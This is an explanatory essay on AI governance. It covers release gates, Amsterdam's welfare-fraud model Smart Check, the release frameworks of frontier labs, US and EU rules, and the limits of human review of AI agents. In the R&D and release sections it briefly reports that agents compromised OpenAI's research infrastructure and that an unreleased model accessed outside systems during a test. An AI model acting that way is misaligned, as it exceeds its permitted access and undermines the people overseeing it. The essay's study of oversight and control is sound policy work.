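An organisation can be legally responsible for an AI system without having technical control over it. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. The benefits office might become legally responsible for a system whose most important training decisions it never saw. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to supply information to those who build on them, which helps, but documents about a model's abilities and limits can't cover every use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned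 about a very similar split, in which one group understands a system while another accepts responsibility for it. To close this gap, the office needs at least one person who understands the model well enough to decide against using it.

### Values written down before training

A developer of general-purpose models can't choose a cut-off for every future use, but can state in advance how a model should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document first published in 2024 and revised several times since. The 2025 versions rank instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of whoever builds a product on the model, then the user's. Product builders and users can change much of the model's default behaviour, but they can't override OpenAI's firmest rules.

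The fraud model's values are hidden in its labels and cut-off, and an outsider might have to infer them from its mistakes. People can read a specification and object to it before a company trains the next model. The benefits office could also use it when choosing a supplier, to check how the developer expects the model to handle conflicts between following instructions and being honest. Such a conflict would arise if an investigator told the model to write a letter falsely claiming that the office had proof of fraud.

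A specification describes how the company intends a model to behave, but training may produce different behaviour. Testers can look for the difference, but precise rules are easier to check than general principles, because testers can count how often a model breaks a rule but may disagree about whether an answer showed good judgement. General principles also do not settle the office's own decision, since an instruction to avoid harm does not determine whether 900 needless checks are worse than 100 missed errors.

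### When AI does the development work

Companies that build frontier models now use AI for much of the work of making the next ones. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's filing to go public in October 2026.

Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes half of a project's time and the other half can't be shortened, even instant coding would only double the speed. A reader commenting on an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, said easier coding had made it possible to try more product ideas, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

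Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, measures research more directly and estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

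OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how often agents succeed at the tasks that researchers give them. In October, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the rise. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

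People might keep control by choosing the research and leaving only its execution to AI, but AI is getting better at choosing too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a person at difficult points in real research. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test took the research question as given, so it does not show whether a model would choose questions that people want answered.

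### What people decide and what they review

According to OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the report needed at least one human intervention. By November the division of work between people and agents was less clear. Researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

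On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used more for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's managers were able to restrict a particular model, but this hardly reduced the total amount of reinforcement learning.

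OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed training limits that would apply to whole laboratories. Each company would commit not to pass a stated limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without approaching the limit. Commercial pressure also works against restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

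On smaller decisions, people increasingly review work that agents have already done. In one case at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made that decision but had not chosen the diagnosis, the repair or the test.

People who review the work of AI agents are short of time. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises an Anthropic study of its own workforce. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour their users worked, and reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their week. The 80% in the title is weaker evidence that reviewers lack time, because it includes time when agents were left waiting overnight, as Neely (2026) observes in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*.

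Reviewers can miss problems even when they have time to look. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports on a trial of Anthropic's coding agent with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Users approved 97% of all the agent's requests for permission, which might be reasonable if nearly all of them were harmless. The automated check is the better safeguard against dangerous commands, but it can't take over the choice of a target or a cut-off, where there may be no dangerous command to find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of such systems weakens the skills reviewers need. They want developers to design agents around what reviewers can do.

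### What the figures leave out

The share of work that AI leads, the success rate and the volume of code all measure output, not human control. A company could report the same 26% whether its researchers examined every important choice or approved summaries without reading them. Counts of human interventions are also hard to interpret, because a low count may mean that the agent did well or that nobody was watching. Anthropic's September post also includes a measure of how well people can oversee its agents and intervene, which comes closer to measuring control.

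Outsiders have had difficulty checking such claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping its competitors. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

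A better measure would record who made the important choices and whether a reviewer knew about them. Suppose the benefits office's developer asks an agent to build the fraud model from the old files. The agent chooses errors as the prediction target, deletes incomplete records and sets the cut-off that gives the best F1 score. Many of the incomplete records belong to people without a permanent address, so the model learns almost nothing about them. The developer reads in a summary that 30% of flags are right and approves the model. Anthropic's index might count this as a task that AI led under human supervision, and OpenAI's as a success. To find out whether the developer had any control over the result, someone would have to check which records the agent deleted and whether the developer knew.

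## Testing a system and deciding whether to release it

A release gate is the decision point between building a system and using it on real cases. Before testing starts, someone chooses the tests and the results the system must achieve. Testers then run the tests, and a named person decides what happens next. In the benefits office that person is the head of benefits, who requires that at least three in every ten flags be actual frauds and that honest claimants be treated similarly in every district.

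The head has four options: release the fraud model for all applications, restrict it to the districts where it did well, send it back for repair, or refuse to use it. Restricting the model makes sense when the testers know why it fails. If nobody can explain why it did badly in two districts, it may do badly in the others next year.

A required result means little if the trial is too small. If investigators check 200 flagged applications, a model that is right 27% of the time would still reach the required 30% by luck in about one trial in five. With 1,000 flagged applications, the chance falls to about one in fifty. Repairs add to the problem because each new version is given another trial. Even if the developer's changes achieved nothing, the 27% model would have a nearly even chance of passing at least one of three trials with 200 applications. The office could limit the number of attempts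 or require a larger trial after each failure.

### Gates that software enforces

A head of benefits who has promised the city savings may be tempted to approve a model that scored 28%. One remedy is to have software enforce the threshold. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes three gates at each of four stages. A metric gate measures performance and safety, a governance gate checks legal and procedural duties, and an eco gate limits carbon emissions and water use. The examples below are for a multilingual customer-service chatbot.

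| Stage | Metric gate | Governance gate | Eco gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each language makes up at least 10% of the training text | Rights to the data, and consent | Energy and water for storing and processing data |
| Training | Outcomes for two groups differ by no more than 0.1 | Lawful handling of protected characteristics | Electricity, carbon and cooling water |
| Deployment | Average toxicity score below 0.05 on hostile test prompts | Human sign-off for high-risk uses | Projected emissions within the organisation's budget |
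| Monitoring | Answers have not drifted past a set limit, and users report no more than five harms a month | Deadlines for dealing with incidents | For example, 50 kg of carbon dioxide per million queries |

The gates run automatically whenever developers try to move a new version to the next stage. If any figure breaches its threshold or any governance check fails, the software blocks the version or limits its use. It also records the figure, the threshold and the evidence, so an auditor can later see why a version passed. A strong result at one gate can't make up for failure at another, unlike in Canada's scored questionnaire, where good safeguards can offset a high risk score.

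People get involved after the software has stopped something. If outcomes for one language group become too unequal, the software blocks the release and opens a repair request, and a reviewer may approve the model only after it passes a new test. If a model becomes more toxic, the software restores the last version that passed, and a safety lead approves the repair. If projected emissions exceed the budget, the person who runs the platform records the trade-offs and signs the release record. This last case seems to leave more room for discretion.

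Catapang connects the design to three traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialism, which judges actions by outcomes, supplies the measurable limits on harm. Deontology, which concerns duties, supplies the prohibitions and required documents. Virtue ethics, which concerns character, supplies the habits of an organisation that takes warnings seriously. Software can enforce a limit or check for a document, but it can do little to instil those habits.

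Exact thresholds also have problems. In one worked example, a chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another, a difference of 0.10. Catapang writes that a threshold of "> 0.1" would flag this result, but 0.10 is not greater than 0.1, so software that followed the rule literally would not flag it. The measure also suits some systems better than others. A fraud model that flagged 2% of applications in one district and 10% in another would pass because the difference is only 0.08, even though people in the second district would be five times as likely to face a check. Organisations can also choose a lenient threshold. Catapang acknowledges this risk and wants an independent review of the reasons for each choice.

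Nobody has shown yet that the gates work. Catapang preregistered an evaluation, which means fixing the method and the measures of success before collecting results. Evaluators would gather 150 proposed changes to AI systems and 40 incidents from systems in use. Two reviewers who did not know the gates' decisions would label each item safe or risky. The evaluators would then calculate how often the gates blocked safe items and how often they passed risky ones. The paper reports no results, and Catapang accepts that the design is untested until someone carries out this plan.

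The planned sample may also be too small to estimate how often the gates miss risky changes, which is the more important question. If 30 of the 150 changes were risky and the gates let three of them through, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Catapang wants separate rates for each stage and measure, which would be even less certain.

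### Human Readiness Levels

A model can pass every technical test and still fail because its users misunderstand it. Engineers rate the maturity of new technology on a nine-step scale called Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA created in the 1970s. Human Readiness Levels are a matching nine-step scale from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines. At the lowest levels, designers establish what they know about future users and their needs. At the middle levels, they test prototypes with users in simulations. At the highest levels, representative users work with the finished system in real conditions, and someone monitors their performance.

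The U.S. Department of Defense's announcement *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) describes the scale as tracking whether a technology is ready for safe and effective human use, so it rates the system rather than the people. In an example from the announcement, an engineer who works on the US Army's software for directing artillery says that soldiers have to process a lot of information quickly, so the simpler the system, the less they have to remember about how to use it.

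The department adopted the scale on 1 August 2025. Congress had already told it, in that year's defence act, to consider using the standard and to report the human readiness of all its major programmes, according to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). Censer, the editor of *Aerospace America*, later reported that Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the standard, expects it to spread through industry as the department writes it into contracts.

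A rating can determine whether a system is released only if someone sets a minimum level. The department's announcement recommends that a system advance on both scales together, but sets no level it must reach before troops use it. For autonomous weapons, an essay from the Hoover Institution suggests using the levels to hold a weapon back until its makers have shown that users can operate it correctly and recognise when it is going wrong.

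The benefits office could apply the idea with little effort. It could give each investigator 50 flagged files, including ten that testers know are honest claims that look suspicious, and count how many of the ten the investigator clears. If most investigators cleared only four, the model would not be ready for that office, even if it met the target of three frauds in ten. The remedy might be a clearer screen, more time for each file or better training. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) applies the scale to systems that rely heavily on AI. An update to such a system can change which mistakes users need to look for, so the test result would go out of date.

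### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced almost the same decision as the benefits office. The city developed a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined it with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and they published their findings in 2025. When Lighthouse requested documents and code in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

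Amsterdam's staff screen new applications and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers.

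Before the system went live, the city hired the consulting firm Deloitte to advise it and consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Members of the council objected to the project, but the city continued. The investigation's main story, which the Pulitzer Center also published, describes officials who followed the emerging best practices and invested a vast amount of time and money.

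Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out gender, ethnic background and other legally protected characteristics. The designers knew, though, that the remaining facts might stand in for them.

The training data was weaker. It came from past investigations, so it could contain the caseworkers' own biases, and the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

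The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse calculated four measures of fairness for this original version, and they gave conflicting results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
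| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a wrong flag for someone who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise the third, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

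The city's choice was reasonable, but even complete success would have left a gap that might matter more to an individual applicant. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data warranted investigation. If the city had reduced wrong flags to 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in theirs. This is because the same share of wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants.

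To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data so that some cases counted more than others. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the rest, it did the opposite. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and being labelled as worth investigating, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other biases. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap.

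In its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than a staff member at recognising applications worth investigating.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023. Smart Check screened every incoming application, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

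Lighthouse suspects that the model flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low, which is unsurprising given that more than half of the training cases were suspicious. A higher cut-off would have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The weights may have suited the old cases better than the new ones, and chance may also have played a part, since a three-month pilot produces fairly few wrong flags in each group. The city also could not compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced them completely. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have made the comparison possible.

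Lighthouse had to trust the city's calculations for these figures, though it saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### Did the gate work, or did it come too late?

Amsterdam did what a release gate requires. It wrote down what its Smart Check model was for, tested it without harming anyone, piloted it for a limited time and stopped when the model missed its aims. Officials who had spent years on Smart Check could easily have raised the cut-off, adjusted the weights again and asked for another pilot. Other places did much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

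Critics can reply that the city should have refused the project at the start. It knew that its labels were subjective and that the people in its training data were very different from its applicants. It had also heard objections from the people the model would be used to assess. The pilot put real applicants through needless investigations, and the money could have paid for other improvements to the welfare office.

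The evidence supports a position between the two. The city could not have known in advance that the model would do no better than its caseworkers. The caseworkers were also biased, so refusing the model would not have given applicants a fair process. The first trial was a sensible way to find out how the model performed, and it did applicants no harm. Starting the live pilot is harder to defend. By then the city knew about the mismatch in the data, and it could have run the reweighted model silently on new applications, with caseworkers still deciding, to see whether the improvement lasted.

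The city needed to answer the Participation Council's objection before it paid for a model, though, because no trial could have settled that disagreement. Someone who thinks a city should not score welfare applicants for suspicion at all will not change their mind because the error rates are equal.

### Who may release a frontier model

In Amsterdam, an elected city government made the decision, but a company that develops a frontier model usually decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to sell. The large laboratories have published frameworks that constrain this decision.

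Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release.

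In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the same month, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI announced that it was preparing a new version of the framework. Distributing the work might bring safety staff closer to the engineers, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to argue against a release.

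Anthropic has changed its policy more often. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the October 2024 procedure, in which staff wrote a report arguing that a model was still far enough from a Capability Threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision.

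By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which is organised around Risk Reports and includes rules for reviews by outside experts. A change in April gave more influence to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its board. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and any reviewers need its approval. These powers make the company's reasoning easier to challenge. They do not let the trust veto a release, though directors it has chosen could presumably try to stop one.

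The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels for risks including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

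| | OpenAI (2025 version) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical capability | Capability Thresholds in 2024, with more emphasis on Risk Reports by 2026 | Critical Capability Levels |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 version) | An internal governance body |
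| Who can intervene | The board and its safety committee | The board | Google's senior management |
| What outsiders see | Test findings with each frontier release | Published Risk Reports with some passages removed | Model cards and safety reports |

All three companies make the final release decision internally. Their staff know the models best and can act quickly, but the people who approve a release are also responsible for revenue, and a rival's release puts pressure on them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that this does not meaningfully increase the risk.

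Published findings help outsiders judge a release decision, but usually reach them too late to change it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". A benefits office that did the same would publish its trial results on the day it started using the model. Reviewers who see the evidence before release, and have enough time and access to assess it, can object while the company can still act.

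### Proposals for government approval

The United States government has moved towards reviewing models before release, mostly without legal force. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window in which companies could show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies, but it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished a framework for testing such models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what thresholds it contained.

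The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. Hess (2026) noted in July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, that it was unclear whether companies could really decline. A company that depends on government contracts or export licences might be reluctant to refuse.

In December the White House's AI task force and the companies set deadlines under a separate agreement, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Auditors would give outsiders a view of the evidence, but they are in a weak position to stop a profitable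 release if the company hires them and can replace them.

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government legal power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals as they stood on 4 December.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Representative Lori Trahan |
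| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Status | New Senate bill | Discussion draft | Revised version of a July bill |

These designs differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company cannot release a model without approval. Where officials can only block a release, the company can release the model unless they act in time. The SAFE AI Act combines the power to block with standards that a model must meet first. It also covers a company's internal use of a model, which a review only at public release would miss.

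None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with support from both parties, and it has just one Republican sponsor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Negotiators have also disagreed about state laws. A Senate draft that month would have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws.

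*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's June critique of an earlier plan, warned that a release requirement would work only to the extent that the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It added that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Speed matters particularly for the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the companies would probably have released several more generations of models.

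## Supervising a system in use

Once the fraud model is running, someone has to notice when it gets a real application wrong and be able to act. Suppose the benefits office has a caseworker oversee the model by reading each flagged application and clearing those that do not need an investigation. European law will require some form of human oversight for many AI systems, and psychologists have long studied how well people do this work.

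### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

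- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities.

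Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum error rate for reviewers. A developer could supply a stop button and a good manual, and the benefits office could appoint a trained caseworker, but the caseworker might still have only two minutes for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. That context includes workload, which the deployer controls.

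For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

An organisation can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. In its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission takes the view that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The Commission planned separate guidance on how to comply with the duties.

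The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by area of use, such as recruitment and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

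Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European benefits office that launched its fraud model in November 2027 could therefore wait more than two and a half years before these duties applied. The delay also means that nobody can yet measure how well Articles 14 and 26 work in practice.

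### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Act requires effective oversight but does not define "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from oversight's purpose of reducing risk and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the caseworker could lack it |
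|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would make a relevant difference | Managers restore every flag that the caseworker clears |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | The screen shows a risk score but not the claimant's documents |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The caseworker is reading the ninetieth file of the day |
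| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk, with due regard for other people's interests | A bonus depends on how many investigations the caseworker opens |

How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard a program's ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues call a control that gives the overseer no power, such as a broken stop button, a pseudo-option. In another of their examples, a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks self-control if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, however good the controls are.

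A person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They add intentions because a responsible person may still misuse the position. For example, a racist overseer of an admissions system could understand the system perfectly and use the override to reject high-ranking applicants of colour.

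*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that people who oversee a system in name only may feel little responsibility for the result, even if they are formally responsible for it.

Some measures help with one condition and harm another. Caseworkers who must write a report each time they override the model may study the files more carefully, but they may also leave a doubtful flag in place because they can't think how to justify clearing it. The office could reduce this problem by occasionally also asking for reasons when a caseworker upholds a flag. Time pressure only does harm, because it limits what overseers can find out and, in extreme cases, prevents them from acting.

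Role conflicts mainly affect intentions. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a hiring manager has to find the best candidates and prevent unfairness in the ranking. These duties conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to job design. An interesting task and some autonomy help people pay attention, and people who find the work satisfying may be more likely to want to do it well.

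Articles 14 and 26 cover power and knowledge fairly thoroughly but are weaker on self-control and intentions, since warning overseers about automation bias does not address the long shifts or bonuses that can undermine them. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the four conditions do not specify how much is enough for a particular system. An organisation has to work that out from the mistakes its overseers catch and miss.

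### How much a reviewer can correct

At the strict cut-off, the fraud model flags 1,000 applications, 300 rightly and 700 wrongly. Suppose an attentive reviewer clears 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, while an inattentive reviewer clears 5% of each.

| | No reviewer | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that remain | 700 | 280 | 665 |
| Right flags that remain | 300 | 270 | 285 |
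| Investigations | 1,000 | 550 | 950 |
| Share of remaining flags that are right | 30% | 49% | 30% |

The attentive reviewer spares 420 people a needless investigation but lets 30 faulty applications through. If each faulty application costs the city $1,000, and leaving aside the reviewer's salary, the review is worthwhile as long as a needless investigation does more than about $71 of harm. The inattentive reviewer clears 50 files, but the remaining flags are no more reliable than before, and the office would get the same result on average by clearing 50 flags at random.

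Neither reviewer sees the 200 faulty applications that the model didn't flag. These are among 9,000 unflagged applications, so the office would have to check about 450 at random to find ten of them. Reviewing flags can reduce false accusations, but it can't correct a model that overlooks one kind of fraud.

A second reviewer would help if both reviewers were attentive and worked independently. If the office investigated only when both agreed, the wrong flags would fall to 112 and the right ones to 243. Two inattentive reviewers would still leave about 632 wrong flags. In practice, a second reviewer would help less than calculated, because both reviewers see the same risk score and probably find the same files difficult.

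The office can't identify an inattentive reviewer from the approval rate alone. Upholding 95% of flags is a bad sign if only 30% are right, but reasonable if 95% are. The office can test reviewers better by mixing in files whose correct answers it already knows. Of 50 planted wrong flags, the attentive reviewer should clear about 30 and the inattentive one two or three. Small tests can expose extreme carelessness but can't reliably detect a gradual decline. If the share of wrong flags a reviewer clears fell from 60% to 50%, a test with 20 planted wrong flags would show ten cleared instead of 12, which could easily be chance.

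### How people use a machine's advice

The reviewers' percentages above are invented, but experiments give some idea of how real people behave. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

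Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to decide without help, 474 to decide with a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to decide with a "generic" program that used both. The generic program strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

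Without any program, participants favoured women over men. The fair program removed this preference but did not reduce bias over nationality. The generic program led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging for a law that calls for overseers to "remain aware" of a bias.

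Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when a program rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The result shows that people can follow a program's advice loosely and still pass on its prejudice.

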